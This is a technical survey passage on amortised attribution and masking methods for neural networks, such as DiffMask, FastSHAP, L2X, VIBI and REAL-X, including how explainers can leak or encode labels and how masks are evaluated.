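They trained a separate network for each classifier on 250,000 images, and each network can produce more than 100 masks per second. To test the masks, they drew the tightest box around each one and counted an error if that box did not overlap enough with a box that people had drawn around the object. For the classifier GoogLeNet, the error was 36.9%, compared with 43.1% for the masks that Fong and Vedaldi fit to each image. A fixed box in the centre of every image had an error of 46.3%.

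Some of this improvement may not come from amortisation. The per-sample masks are optimised only for the deletion game, without a ResNet-50 to help find the object. The ResNet-50 was trained to recognise the same 1,000 classes, so it could help outline an object even if GoogLeNet relied mostly on part of it. The classifier does have some influence, since the masks for AlexNet, an older and weaker classifier, were slightly larger. Dabkowski and Gal also trained a masking network from scratch on small images and got clear masks, so the method does not depend on a pretrained network. They acknowledge that the masking network may have its own biases and leave these for later study.

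### The Readout Bottleneck

The Readout Bottleneck, the amortised method of Schulz and colleagues, predicts the mask from the classifier's own activations, so it needs no separate vision network. It uses the same noise formula and score in bits as the Per-Sample Bottleneck.

1. Run the image through the classifier without noise and record the activations at five depths. In ResNet-50, these are the outputs of four successive blocks of layers and the final class scores.
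2. Resize the recorded grids to the grid of the bottleneck layer and stack them, so that every position has one long list of numbers. With ResNet-50's usual channel counts, the list has 4,840 entries.
3. Apply three 1 × 1 convolutions, with a sigmoid at the end, to obtain λ.
4. Run the classifier again with the bottleneck in place, mixing each activation with noise according to λ.
5. Compute the cross-entropy plus β times the information term, and update only the three convolutions.

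A new image needs only the first three steps, because the score in bits depends only on λ and activations from the first pass.

A 1 × 1 convolution applies the same small network to each position separately. This is enough here because the deeper activations already depend on large parts of the image, and the class scores depend on all of it.

Schulz and colleagues trained the readout network on the ImageNet training set with β = 10/k. They report 20 passes through the data in the main text but 10 in the appendix. According to the appendix, they also placed the bottleneck one block earlier in ResNet-50 than for the Per-Sample Bottleneck, so amortisation may not explain all the differences between the two methods' results.

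The loss includes the correct label, but the readout network does not receive it. Users therefore cannot request a map for a particular class, as they can with Dabkowski and Gal's masking network. The readout network also cannot use the label to remove evidence for other classes, as the per-sample search can. ResNet-50 classified 66.0% of images correctly with the readout network's masks and 76.0% without a mask. At least one image in ten was therefore classified correctly only without the mask, and for those images a region assigned zero bits may still be necessary for the correct classification.

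### Dropping words layer by layer

The readout network's inputs include the final class scores, so the mask can depend on the classifier's prediction. De Cao and colleagues argue that this can introduce hindsight bias, and their method for language models, DiffMask, predicts the mask using only the hidden states up to a chosen layer ℓ.

They apply it to BERT, a widely used language model that represents a text as one vector per token (a word or part of a word) and updates these vectors layer by layer. DiffMask attaches a small classifier to the token embeddings and to each layer, which makes 13 classifiers for a 12-layer model. For each token i, the classifier at layer k reads the token's embedding and its hidden state at that layer, and outputs a vote v between 0 and 1. The mask entry is the product of the votes up to layer ℓ:

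z_i = v_i⁽⁰⁾ · v_i⁽¹⁾ · … · v_i⁽ˡ⁾.

One vote of zero is enough to drop a token, and no later layer can bring it back. If the probabilities of keeping a token are 0.95, 0.9 and 0.1 at the first three stages, the probability that it survives all three is about 0.09. The method then masks the original embeddings and runs the whole model again:

masked embedding = z_i · x_i + (1 − z_i) · b.

The replacement value b is a learned vector, because a vector of zeros may mean something to the model. Training adjusts b together with the classifiers. A variant of the method masks hidden states at a chosen layer instead of the input, with a separate learned vector for each layer.

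A learned replacement value is only reliable if many examples share it. When De Cao and colleagues fitted the hidden-state version to a single sentence, it masked every hidden state at every layer. The replacement vectors had adapted to that sentence, so the model could make the same prediction without any of the original states. Vectors shared across thousands of sentences with different predictions can't do this.

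DiffMask keeps as few tokens as possible while limiting the change in the model's output. Training searches for

max over κ, min over the classifiers and b: sum over examples of [tokens kept + κ · (D − limit)],

where D is the KL divergence of the masked model's output from the original one, and κ ≥ 0 is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that training adjusts to enforce the limit. When D is above the limit, κ rises and preserving the output becomes more important. When D is below it, κ falls and the classifiers can drop more tokens. For sentiment, the limit was 0.5 nats. If the original model is certain of its answer, this allows the probability of that answer to fall to 61%.

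All examples share one κ, so training enforces the limit only on average, although the stated aim is to keep every example within it. With a limit of 0.5, for instance, half of the examples could have a divergence of 0.1 and the other half 0.9.

### Gates that can close completely

Gradient descent cannot minimise the number of kept tokens directly, because a small change in a mask entry almost never changes the count. DiffMask therefore makes each vote random and minimises the expected count. It uses Hard Concrete gates, which *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (Louizos, 2017) introduced to remove weights from a network during training.

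A gate takes a random number u between 0 and 1 and a location γ, which here comes from the small classifier. In the usual form, given in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), it computes

s = sigmoid((ln u − ln(1 − u) + γ)/τ),

z = min(1, max(0, s · (r − l) + l)).

The first line gives a number between 0 and 1 that is usually near one of the ends if τ is small. The second stretches this range to run from l to r and cuts off whatever falls outside 0 to 1. As l is negative, all the stretched values below zero become exactly zero. (The version that De Cao and colleagues print has l and r swapped, which would make a larger γ close the gate, contrary to their own description.)

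They set τ = 0.2, l = −0.2 and r = 1. The gate is then open whenever s exceeds 1/6, and the probability of this is

P(z ≠ 0) = sigmoid(γ + 0.32).

*Sparsifying Parametric Models with L0 Regularization* (2024) derives this kind of penalty from the cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that a random quantity lies below a threshold. The penalty changes smoothly with γ, so gradient descent can minimise its sum over tokens. At γ = 0, the gate is exactly zero in 42% of samples, above 0.9 in 38% and in between in 20%. Because the classifiers have not yet learned what to mask, training starts with γ near 5, where the gate is open in 99.5% of samples.

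After training, a token's attribution score is the probability that its mask entry is not zero. A small nonzero entry counts the same as an entry of one, because an embedding scaled close to zero may still carry all its information, like the dimmed pixel earlier. Unlike the mask entries of the noise bottleneck, these entries can be exactly zero, so a score near zero means that the prediction held during training even though the token was almost always completely removed.

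### What DiffMask found in a sentiment classifier

De Cao and colleagues trained DiffMask on 8,544 sentences from film reviews to explain a BERT model that classifies sentiment. On the validation sentences, the model's F₁ score, which combines precision and recall, was 37.9% before masking and 38.3% with 46.3% of the input tokens masked. With the hidden-state version, which masked 67.6% of the states, the F₁ score was 38.9%. Across five runs with different random seeds, DiffMask's scores for input tokens had a standard deviation of 0.05.

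These F₁ scores compare the predictions with human labels, so they do not show that each prediction stayed the same. With an F₁ of only 38%, the model must make many mistakes, and masking could correct some of them and introduce others without changing the score much. The limit on the change in output is more direct evidence, but it holds only on average. The share of sentences on which the masked and original models agree would show how often masking preserved the prediction.

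The classifiers could drop determiners, punctuation and pronouns from the input throughout the validation set, but they usually kept adjectives and nouns for more layers. They kept strongly positive and negative words the longest.

The markers that BERT adds at the start and end of a text were dispensable as inputs, but their hidden states were the most important of all. De Cao and colleagues suggest that the model can infer where the markers belong and uses the end marker's state to collect information from the rest of the sentence. The final sentiment layer reads only the start marker's last hidden state, so that state should score highest. It did in 99% of sentences with DiffMask, compared with 71% with the Per-Sample Bottleneck.

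The layer at which a token disappears gives information that a single attribution map lacks. In one example, a 24-layer BERT model answers a question about where the Broncos practised before the Super Bowl, and the passage also names the hotel where they stayed. The classifiers drop the hotel only after 13 to 16 layers, evidently because earlier hidden states don't provide enough information to rule it out. A more powerful classifier might find that information earlier, so the depth depends partly on the explainer, but De Cao and colleagues note that results changed little when they tried other designs.

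### Learning from measured removals

An explainer network can also learn to predict the effect of removing features. The simplest way is to compute explanations for many examples with a slow method and train a network to reproduce them, but for Shapley values this would take an enormous amount of computation. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, train a network without ever computing a correct explanation. Each step draws an example x, a class y and a random subset s of the features, and measures the output v(s) with only those features present. The loss is

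(v(s) − v(none) − sum of the predicted scores of the features in s)².

A single measurement gives little information about any one feature, but minimising squared error over many of them averages out the differences between subsets. Each subset is drawn with a probability given by the Shapley kernel, which gives higher probability to very small and very large subsets. If subsets are drawn this way and the scores must add up to v(all) − v(none), the scores that exactly minimise the error are the Shapley values.

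The features A and B from earlier, either of which is enough on its own, show why the scores must have the right total. With two features, the kernel draws only {A} and {B}, and the output is 1 either way. Minimizing the loss alone would give each feature a score of 1, for a total of 2 instead of 1. FastSHAP can correct this by dividing the difference equally between the features, which lowers both scores to ½. Jethani and colleagues left out the correction in their image experiments and report that it was not needed for good maps. With many features, the kernel also draws subsets that contain nearly all of them, which presumably keeps the total close to the right value.

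By default, FastSHAP uses a second model, trained to match the original model's output when some features are missing. This avoids giving the original model inputs unlike its training data, but it changes what the scores explain. Suppose a model uses only feature A, and feature B is an exact copy of A. When A is missing, the second model can infer it from B, so each feature gets a score of ½ even though the original model ignores B. If missing features are instead replaced with fixed values and given to the original model, A gets the full score. Sarpong and Commey note that removal by conditioning on the remaining features and removal by substitution agree only when the features are independent. FastSHAP works with either type of removal.

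Jethani and colleagues compared FastSHAP's scores on four tabular datasets, with 12 to 96 features, against Shapley values computed by running Kernel SHAP until it converged. Sampling methods needed 200 to 2,000 model evaluations per example to match the accuracy of one pass through the FastSHAP network.

For images, they divided each picture into 14 × 14 regions and measured the time in minutes on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Grad-CAM is a common method that uses gradients at the last convolutional layer.

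| | Training | Explaining 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 146 | 0.04 |
| Kernel SHAP with the second model | 73 | 586 |
| Grad-CAM | none | 0.30 |

FastSHAP makes up for its longer training time after explaining about 125 images when compared with Kernel SHAP, but only after more than half a million when compared with Grad-CAM. It was better than Kernel SHAP at finding regions whose removal changes the prediction (0.51 against 0.61, where lower is better) and slightly worse at finding regions that preserve it (0.79 against 0.82, where higher is better). Kernel SHAP would reach the exact Shapley values with enough samples, but its maps were still noisy with the default number.

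FastSHAP scores features separately for each class. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) show in *Don't be fooled* that the top-scoring features for a class can leave out evidence against it, making the class look more likely than it is. Their alternative, FastSHAP-KL, scores features by how well they preserve the probabilities of all classes.

### Random masks or chosen masks

In DiffMask and the Readout Bottleneck, the explainer's output determines which masks are applied during training, so gradient descent can find masks that exploit the model's weaknesses. FastSHAP draws masks at random, independently of the explainer's output, so predicting unusual masks does not lower the explainer's loss. Comparing the explainer's predictions with the effects of new removals also measures its errors directly. This kind of training needs only the model's outputs, not its gradients, so it also works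 for models such as decision trees.

But a score for each feature provides less information than a mask about how features work together. If a model needs both A and B, their Shapley values are ½ and ½, the same as when either is enough. The smallest sufficient mask distinguishes the two cases because it keeps both features in the first and only one in the second. Keeping only the highest-scoring features may also fail to preserve the prediction, because training doesn't test for this.

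### Attribution while a model is reasoning

Speed matters most when a model generates long outputs and every part needs its own explanation. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains vision–language models that write a long chain of reasoning about an image before they answer. It estimates how much each region of the image contributed to the text of each reasoning step.

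Their method first groups the image's tokens into 16 to 128 regions, using features from DINOv3, a separate vision model. To remove a region, it blocks all attention to the region's tokens at every layer. The effect is the drop in the log-probability of the text that the model had already written. Measuring this for every region and every step would take far too long, so a linear estimator predicts it from attention weights that the model computes anyway:

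score of a region = Σ w_h · (average attention from the step's text to the region in head h).

Each attention head has one weight w_h, so a model with 32 layers of 36 heads has 1,152 weights. The weights capture differences in how well each head's attention predicts the effect of removing a region.

For each training sample, Kang and colleagues draw 32 random masks, each removing several regions, and measure their effects. The estimator adds the scores of the kept regions, subtracts those of the removed regions, and learns weights that make this total correlate with the measurements. (The signs are inconsistent as printed, because removing an important region lowers the total but increases the measured drop. They are consistent if the measurement is the log-probability that remains after masking.) Some masks remove two redundant regions together, so both can receive credit that they would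 not get from leave-one-out.

Training on 2,000 examples takes about 4.5 hours on one graphics card. On Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, one of the four models tested, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects averaged 0.72, compared with 0.71 for the best gradient-based method and 0.40 for the plain average of the attention weights. The estimator took 0.024 seconds per ten tokens of text, about a hundredth of the gradient-based method's 2.60 seconds. However, random scores had a correlation of 0.31, when they should average close to zero, so the values are probably not ordinary rank correlations. They are safer for comparing methods than as absolute measures of accuracy.

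Because training uses only the correlation, the scores rank the regions but do not estimate the drop in log-probability. To show which parts of a region matter most, the method spreads the region's score according to DINOv3's attention, so the finer detail in the maps comes from DINOv3 and not from the model being explained.

The estimator's accuracy depends on the kinds of task in its training data. After training only on mathematics problems, its correlation was 0.72 on other mathematics problems but 0.54 on documents. Training on a mixture of tasks removed this gap. Kang and colleagues also train only on samples that the model answered correctly. When the model goes on to answer incorrectly, the estimator's accuracy falls after about 20% of the reasoning. They treat the fall as an early warning of failure, but it also means that the attributions are less reliable for wrong answers, which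 someone looking for errors would most want to inspect.

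## When the mask itself gives away the class

Dabkowski and Gal's masking network, the Readout Bottleneck and DiffMask all leave the model being explained fixed, so it has to classify masked inputs unlike its training data. Three other amortised methods, L2X, INVASE and VIBI, avoid this by training a second model, the predictor, on masked inputs jointly with the explainer network. But Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues showed in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) that with joint training, the explainer can encode the class in its choice of which features to keep, and the predictor can infer the class from that choice regardless of the features' values.

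### Training the explainer and the predictor together

L2X, which Chen, Song and colleagues introduced in 2018, keeps at most k features. Its explainer network gives every feature a selection probability, and the method draws k times from these probabilities. Each draw is a soft version of picking one feature, which lets gradients pass through it. The mask s then takes, for each feature, the largest value from any draw. Training adjusts both networks to

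maximise the average of log q(y | s · x),

where q(y | s · x) is the probability that the predictor gives to the target y. The target can be the true label or the output of a model that one wants to explain.

INVASE (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) decides on each feature separately and penalises the number it keeps:

maximise the average of [log q(y | masked x) − λ · number of features kept].

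The full objective also subtracts the log-probability computed by a third network, which receives the whole input. This term doesn't depend on the mask, so it leaves the best solution unchanged and only makes the gradients less noisy.

VIBI adds an information bottleneck to the design of L2X. Bang, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach*, first group the features into chunks, such as words or square patches of pixels. The explainer gives each chunk j a probability p_j, and k soft draws produce the mask z. From the masked input t = z · x, the predictor has to reproduce the output y of the model being explained. The aim is to maximise the usual bottleneck objective, I(t;y) − β I(x;t), and the predictor's average log-probability again stands in for the first term. For the second term, Bang and colleagues use two inequalities:

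I(x;t) ≤ I(x;z) + C ≤ average of KL[p(z|x) ‖ r(z)] + C,

where r(z) is a simple distribution over masks. The constant C has no effect on training, so the loss for one example is

−log q(y|t) + β · KL[p(z|x) ‖ r(z)].

For one draw, the divergence is the sum over chunks of p_j ln(p_j/r_j). Suppose r gives equal probability to all 49 patches of a digit image. The divergence is then zero if the explainer spreads its probability evenly, and ln 49 ≈ 3.9 nats if it puts all its probability on one patch. At β = 0.1, the value used for the main results, a divergence of 3.9 nats adds 0.39 to the loss.

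The term penalises the choice of chunks but not their content, so the penalty is the same for a detailed patch as for a blank one. The content is accounted for in C, which for a discrete input can be the entropy of the whole input. I(x;t) cannot exceed that entropy anyway, so the bound barely constrains it. Bang and colleagues argue that their bottleneck favours selecting "great" and "thought-provoking" from a film review over selecting "great" twice, because the repetition is redundant. But the divergence depends only on the selection probabilities, so it is the same for both pairs if the explainer gives them the same probabilities. Any preference for the more varied pair has to come from the first term.

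### A code made of pixel positions

The MNIST images of handwritten digits have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels and ten classes. Suppose that the explainer learns to recognise the digits itself. It could then keep only the first pixel of the top row for every "1", only the second for every "2", and so on up to the tenth for every "0". These pixels are nearly always black, so their values say almost nothing about the digit. But during joint training the predictor can learn that a mask with only the third pixel open always goes with a "3". It then gives the right answer from a blank corner of the image. (This requires a marker for withheld pixels that differs from black. If the method replaces them with zeros and black is also zero, the code has to use brighter pixels.)

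The objective favours this label encoding over a mask that selects real evidence for the digit. If the evidence mask needs 20 pixels to reach the same accuracy, INVASE's penalty is 20λ for that mask and only λ for the one-pixel code. Using an empty mask for the tenth digit lowers the code's average to 0.9 pixels if all digits are equally common.

Jethani and colleagues prove a general version for penalties like INVASE's. If the input fully determines the class, there are no more classes than features, and every additional feature raises the penalty, then the best solution keeps at most one feature per example. With D features, there are D + 1 masks that keep at most one feature, which is enough to give each class its own mask, so keeping a second feature can only add to the penalty.

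The lemma assumes that both networks are flexible enough to learn the code, and it describes the best solution, which training may not reach. Noisy labels do not prevent encoding, because each mask could stand for a different list of class probabilities, and 784 pixels allow 307,721 masks with at most two open entries.

In one experiment, L2X classified 96.0% of the MNIST test images correctly with k = 1. For some digits, a version of the joint method with an INVASE-style penalty kept only a few pixels or none.

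### Whether the argument reaches VIBI

Two of the lemma's conditions hold for VIBI on MNIST. The target is the class chosen by a fixed model, which the input fully determines, and there are more patches (49) than classes (ten). The third condition fails because VIBI keeps a fixed number of patches and has no penalty that grows with the number kept, so the lemma does not apply as stated. The lemma does not apply to L2X for the same reason, but L2X still learned a code. Choosing 4 of 49 patches gives 211,876 possible masks, far more than a code for ten digits needs.

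VIBI's extra term is relevant to encoding because I(x;z) is the information that the choice of chunks carries about the input, which is the information a code must use. Suppose that r matches how often the explainer uses each mask. A code for ten equally common digits then has an information term of ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats, or 0.23 after multiplying by β = 0.1. Compared with guessing, the code lowers the prediction loss by up to 2.3 nats, which far outweighs this penalty. If r is uniform, the term doesn't discourage the code at all, because it is 3.9 nats whether the explainer always keeps the same patch or uses a different patch for each digit.

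A much larger β could remove the code, but it would also stop the explainer from adapting the mask to the example. Small changes in β seem to have little effect. *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022) reports that VIBI's faithfulness score on film reviews was 56.0% at β = 0.1 and 56.7% at β = 0.3, with the other setting unchanged.

The tests by Bang and colleagues cannot rule out encoding, but they did find a different leak. Soft masks leave small nonzero values in the withheld patches, and the predictor can use these. With four patches per digit, VIBI's predictor matched the model's output for 94.8% of images under soft masks, but for only 77.5% when the withheld patches were exactly zero. For L2X the figures were 95.3% and 65.0%. Setting the patches to zero closes this leak, but the predictor was still trained with the explainer, so a code based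 on the positions of the selected patches would still work.

People can partly check whether the selected words themselves carry evidence, because they have never learned a code that links the mask to the class. Bang and colleagues showed crowd workers five words from a film review and asked whether the review was positive, negative or neutral. Their answers matched the model's output for 44.7% of reviews with VIBI's words and 35.6% with L2X's, while guessing would match about 33%. This suggests that VIBI's words carry some evidence people can read. VIBI's own predictor reached 65.7% with five words and exact zeros, but the gap does not prove that the mask encoded the class, because the predictor chose between two answers and the workers chose among three.

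### Features that only direct the decision

The choice of which features to keep can also stand in for a feature that determines which others matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting mortality in patients with chest pain. Images of the heart are informative when the level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be more informative when it is normal. An explainer can keep the heart image for patients with abnormal troponin and the X-ray for the rest, so the predictor can infer the troponin result from the kind of image it receives. Troponin is then missing from the explanation, even though it affected every prediction.

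*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives a small example in which this is easy to calculate. The features a, b and c are independent fair coin flips with values 0 or 1. If c = 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9, and if c = 0, it equals b with probability 0.9. One possible mask keeps only a when c = 1 and only b when c = 0. A predictor trained jointly with the mask can learn that the kept feature is always the relevant one and predict that the label equals it with probability 0.9. The average loss is then 0.325 nats, the same as with all three features. Keeping c as well would increase the penalty without reducing this loss, so the best joint solution leaves c out for any λ above zero.

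Jethani and colleagues prove this for any decision tree whose final branches use different sets of features, again assuming a penalty that rises with each feature selected. They also tested it on artificial data with eleven features. In one dataset, the label depends on features 1 and 2 when the eleventh is negative, and on features 3 to 6 otherwise. A correct explanation would therefore always include the eleventh feature, but INVASE kept it in only 41.1% of the examples and L2X in 24.3%. According to Jethani and colleagues, INVASE kept it at all only because training didn't reach the best solution, while L2X's objective doesn't reward dropping a feature when k leaves room for it.

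### A judge trained on random masks

The code works only because the predictor trains on the explainer's own masks. EVAL-X, the test that Jethani and colleagues propose, trains a separate judge on masks that keep each feature with probability ½, regardless of the input. The shape of such a mask says nothing about the class. The ideal judge therefore predicts the label from the values of the kept features alone. (A judge retrained on the explainer's masks would learn the code too.)

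REAL-X uses the same idea to produce explanations. It trains a predictor on random masks and an explainer to find small masks with which that predictor does well. To check that any improvement comes from the random masks, Jethani and colleagues also built BASE-X, which uses the same optimisation method but trains the predictor jointly with the explainer. Their accuracies on MNIST were as follows.

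| | With the method's own predictor | With EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |

A classifier that always predicted "1", the most common digit in the test set, would also be 11.4% accurate, so L2X's single pixel gave EVAL-X no useful information.

The figures may not rank the methods fairly. For each method, Jethani and colleagues chose the setting that kept the fewest pixels while its own accuracy stayed within 5% of a model with the full image. This rule generally favours masks that successfully encode the class. For L2X, the chosen setting kept only one pixel, and L2X might have done better under EVAL-X with more.

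Random masks also differ greatly from the masks being evaluated. On MNIST they keep 392 pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 14, so EVAL-X's training practically never included a mask with one pixel or even fifty. This difference may explain some of the low scores. Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X on the artificial data, where they could train a separate model for each of the 2,048 subsets of eleven features. REAL-X ranked first by both measures, although L2X and INVASE swapped ranks on one dataset. But with eleven features, each mask comes up about once in 2,048 training draws, so the check does not show how EVAL-X behaves with 784 pixels.

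Two radiologists ranked explanations for 50 chest X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart, a test that doesn't rely on a trained model to judge the explanations. REAL-X ranked best, with an average rank of 1.08, followed by BASE-X (2.29), INVASE (2.85) and L2X (3.57). L2X's own predictor was right for 75.0% of the X-rays, but EVAL-X was right for only 54.0% with the same selections, which is close to chance because about half of the images show the disease.

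### What REAL-X costs

On the artificial data, REAL-X always kept the eleventh feature, but it also kept more irrelevant features than INVASE. On the dataset described above, 10.7% of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for INVASE and 22.0% for L2X. Jethani and colleagues attribute REAL-X's extra irrelevant features to the requirement that the predictor work with random selections. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand generated data by the same rule in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) and measured 41.9% for REAL-X and 10.2% for INVASE, so the share of irrelevant features can be much larger than Jethani and colleagues found.

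Training can also fail. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani and colleagues report that REAL-X did not train successfully on hospital discharge summaries with any of five penalty settings.

On MNIST, REAL-X's accuracy still falls by seven points under EVAL-X, although both predictors learned from the same kind of mask. This is probably because the explainer finds masks that suit one predictor's errors, and a second network doesn't share all of those errors.

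### Leaks that survive random masks

Random masks prevent the predictor from learning a code, but the explainer can still use the values of withheld features to decide which features to keep. Oosterhuis and colleagues give an example with two independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and their sum as the label. When a predictor trained on random masks receives an empty one, its best guess under squared error is the average label, 1. The explainer can therefore keep neither feature when the sum is 1 and both otherwise, so anyone who knows this rule can infer the sum from an empty mask. Every prediction is then correct with one feature kept on average, whereas a rule that didn't use withheld values would always have to keep both features to avoid errors.

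Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selection rule avoids this leakage exactly when the probability of each mask depends only on the values of the features that mask keeps. The rule above fails this condition because whether it keeps neither feature depends on the values of both.

One test of existing methods used ten binary features, for which it was possible to calculate the approximate maximum accuracy without leakage for a given number of selected features. L2X, INVASE and REAL-X all exceeded this limit, as did TabNet, which selects features and makes predictions within one network. TabNet needed only two features to predict perfectly, although the label depends on all ten.

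Puli and colleagues define encoding in nearly the same way. An explanation encodes if knowing that the explainer chose these features changes the probability of the label, even for someone who already knows their values. In the example with a, b and c, the value of a alone gives the label a probability of 0.7. Knowing that a was chosen because c = 1 raises this to 0.9.

EVAL-X doesn't use that extra knowledge, but it can still give the encoding mask the best score. That mask, which hides c and keeps only the relevant one of a and b, has a loss of 0.441 nats under EVAL-X, compared with 0.611 for always keeping a and 0.693 for always keeping c. If the explanation may contain only one feature, the encoding mask therefore has the lowest loss. If two are allowed, keeping c as well as the relevant feature lowers the loss to 0.325. The same losses apply with REAL-X's predictor, so adding c is worthwhile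 only when the penalty λ is below 0.116 nats.

Puli and colleagues prove that the explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes, but that an encoding explanation can score highest when the number of features is limited. They propose measuring encoding as the mutual information between the label and whether the explainer chose a set of features, given those features' values. This quantity is zero only for explanations without encoding, and it is 0.147 bits for the mask that hides c. Their score, STRIPE-X, uses it to rank every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one. They used STRIPE-X to find encoding in explanations that language models wrote for the sentiment of film reviews.

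That ranking is strict enough to place a mask that always keeps c, which on its own carries no information about the label, above one that keeps whichever of a and b is relevant. Reporting the accuracy under EVAL-X and the amount of encoding separately seems more informative for most purposes.

### Preventing leakage

Oosterhuis and colleagues prevent leakage with SUWR, a method that starts with every feature hidden. At each step it either stops or reveals more features, based only on the values already revealed, and it never hides a feature it has revealed. The values still hidden at the end therefore cannot have affected the selection.

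SUWR has to make its first selection without seeing any of the input, so that selection is the same for every example. Oosterhuis and colleagues show that if every combination of feature values is possible, no explanation limited to one feature can adapt to the example without leaking. SUWR also runs its selection network once per step, which is slow for large inputs. On a dataset of clothing images, it was still more accurate than REAL-X, and it did better with six patches than a single fixed selection did with ten. SUWR explains its own predictor, so explaining an existing model would require training that predictor to reproduce the model's output.

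*Hide&amp;Seek* (2026) changes the replacement values instead. A fixed value such as zero shows the predictor which features the mask removed, and random values can hide this. The method is guaranteed not to leak if the replacement values are drawn from the distribution of the missing features given the kept ones. That distribution is hard to sample, so in practice the method draws each feature separately from its own distribution, and the guarantee no longer holds. For images, independent draws would look like noise around any kept region and could still reveal the mask.

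For text, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) proposes that the predictor first decide from the full text, and that the selected words then lead it to the same decision. Many selections can pass this check, so the approach needs a further rule for choosing meaningful evidence among them.

A check that uses only the predicted label is easy to satisfy. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a procedure that uses nothing about a model except the label it predicts for a film review, and selects words associated with that label as the explanation. With ten words per review, EVAL-X reached 83.7% accuracy, above the threshold for detecting encoding.

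### Masks fitted to a given class

A per-sample method also starts from a class, which the user chooses before the search for a mask begins. The model being explained is fixed, so it cannot learn to read the class from a code in the mask, but the chosen class can still affect which evidence the search withholds.

This may explain much of the accuracy gap between Schulz and colleagues' two bottlenecks. At β = 10/k, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.0% to 98.4% with the Per-Sample Bottleneck, which uses the correct label, but fell to 66.0% with the Readout Bottleneck, which does not receive it.

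Schulz and colleagues observe that the masked model usually gives the target class a probability close to 1, and they take this as a sign that the mask removed only evidence against that class. They may well be right, but what counts as evidence against the class depends on the label the mask is fitted to. Suppose a classifier adds up evidence for "dog" and "cat", and a photograph contains features worth 3 for dog and 2 for cat. The difference of 1 gives dog a probability of 73%. A mask fitted to "dog" can remove the cat features and raise this to 95%, while a mask fitted to "cat" can remove the dog features and give cat 88%. Each mask removes only evidence against its class, and each makes the classifier's output much less ambiguous than it was for the full photograph.

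The two readings are compatible because the mask brings in the label by removing evidence for the other classes. The high accuracy shows that the search for a mask succeeded, but not that the classifier originally relied on the features that remain. Fitting masks to randomly chosen wrong classes would show how far the label alone can determine the result. If the masked classifier predicted the chosen wrong class for most images, we could learn little about the images from its 98.4% accuracy with the right class.

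The drop to 66.0% with the Readout Bottleneck is consistent with this, although a shared network may also produce worse masks. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani and colleagues prove more generally that selected features can predict the true label better on average than the whole input does only if that label was used to select them. The proof concerns the true probabilities in the data, so it does not strictly apply to a fixed classifier, which might improve when a mask removes distractions. But a mask computed from the image alone that raised ResNet-50 from 76.0% to 98.4% would amount to a far better classifier, so it is much more likely that most of the gain comes from the label.

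They found the same effect in tests on heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital discharge summaries. When they used the true label to choose which class to explain, the highest-scoring features from many of the seven methods predicted that label better than the full input did. Errors in the judge could account for some of this. FastSHAP-KL and a related sampling-based method, which are designed to preserve the probabilities of all classes, also outperformed the full input in two cases, but by less.

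Using the predicted class avoids leaking the true label, since the prediction depends only on the input. But it can still make the prediction look too certain. Jethani and colleagues describe a patient whose discharge summary implies a 55% chance of readmission. If the explanation drops "denies" from "denies chest pain", the chance may appear to be 80%. A doctor who reads only the highlighted words would miss the evidence against readmission.

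Explaining the same class for every example keeps the choice of class from revealing anything about an individual example. This is reasonable when, for instance, a chemist wants to know which parts of a molecule make a model predict that it will stop bacteria from growing. The map then shows evidence for that outcome, but not how the model compares that outcome with the alternatives.

A per-sample bottleneck could show that balance by preserving the model's whole output instead of one class. It would replace the cross-entropy with the KL divergence between the original and masked outputs, which DiffMask already limits. For the photograph above, the mask would have to keep enough evidence on both sides to leave dog at about 73%. In the three medical tests, methods of this kind had the best average log-probability for the heart recordings (−0.068 against −0.069 for the best method that explained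 only the predicted class) and the retinal photographs (−1.400 against −1.443), but not for the discharge summaries (−0.618 against −0.614). The differences are small except on the retinal photographs.

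## How masks are tested

Nobody knows the correct attribution map for a photograph, so no test can compare a mask with it. Schulz and colleagues point out that a map with an odd-looking highlight may be wrong, or it may correctly show that the classifier works in an odd way. Most tests therefore check something that a good map should predict, usually how the classifier responds when parts of the image are removed.

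### Removing tiles in order

The degradation test divides the image into square tiles, 8 or 14 pixels wide in the experiments by Schulz and colleagues, and ranks them by total attribution. It then replaces the tiles one by one with a constant value and records the probability of the target class after each step. With a good map, the probability falls quickly when the highest-ranked tiles are replaced first and stays high for as long as possible when the lowest-ranked tiles are replaced first.

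Schulz and colleagues remove image tiles in two orders, most relevant first and least relevant first, because classifiers are sensitive to small changes and removing a tile can disrupt the output even if the tile contained no real evidence. They rescale the probabilities so that the average is 1 on intact images and 0 on fully degraded ones. The final score is the area between the probability curves for the two orders.

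Here is an example with invented numbers for an image of four tiles:

| Tiles removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked first | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest-ranked first | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |

With straight lines between the points, the area under the first curve is 0.3125 and the area under the second is 0.6875, so the score is 0.375. Reversing the ranking would give −0.375, and random rankings score zero on average.

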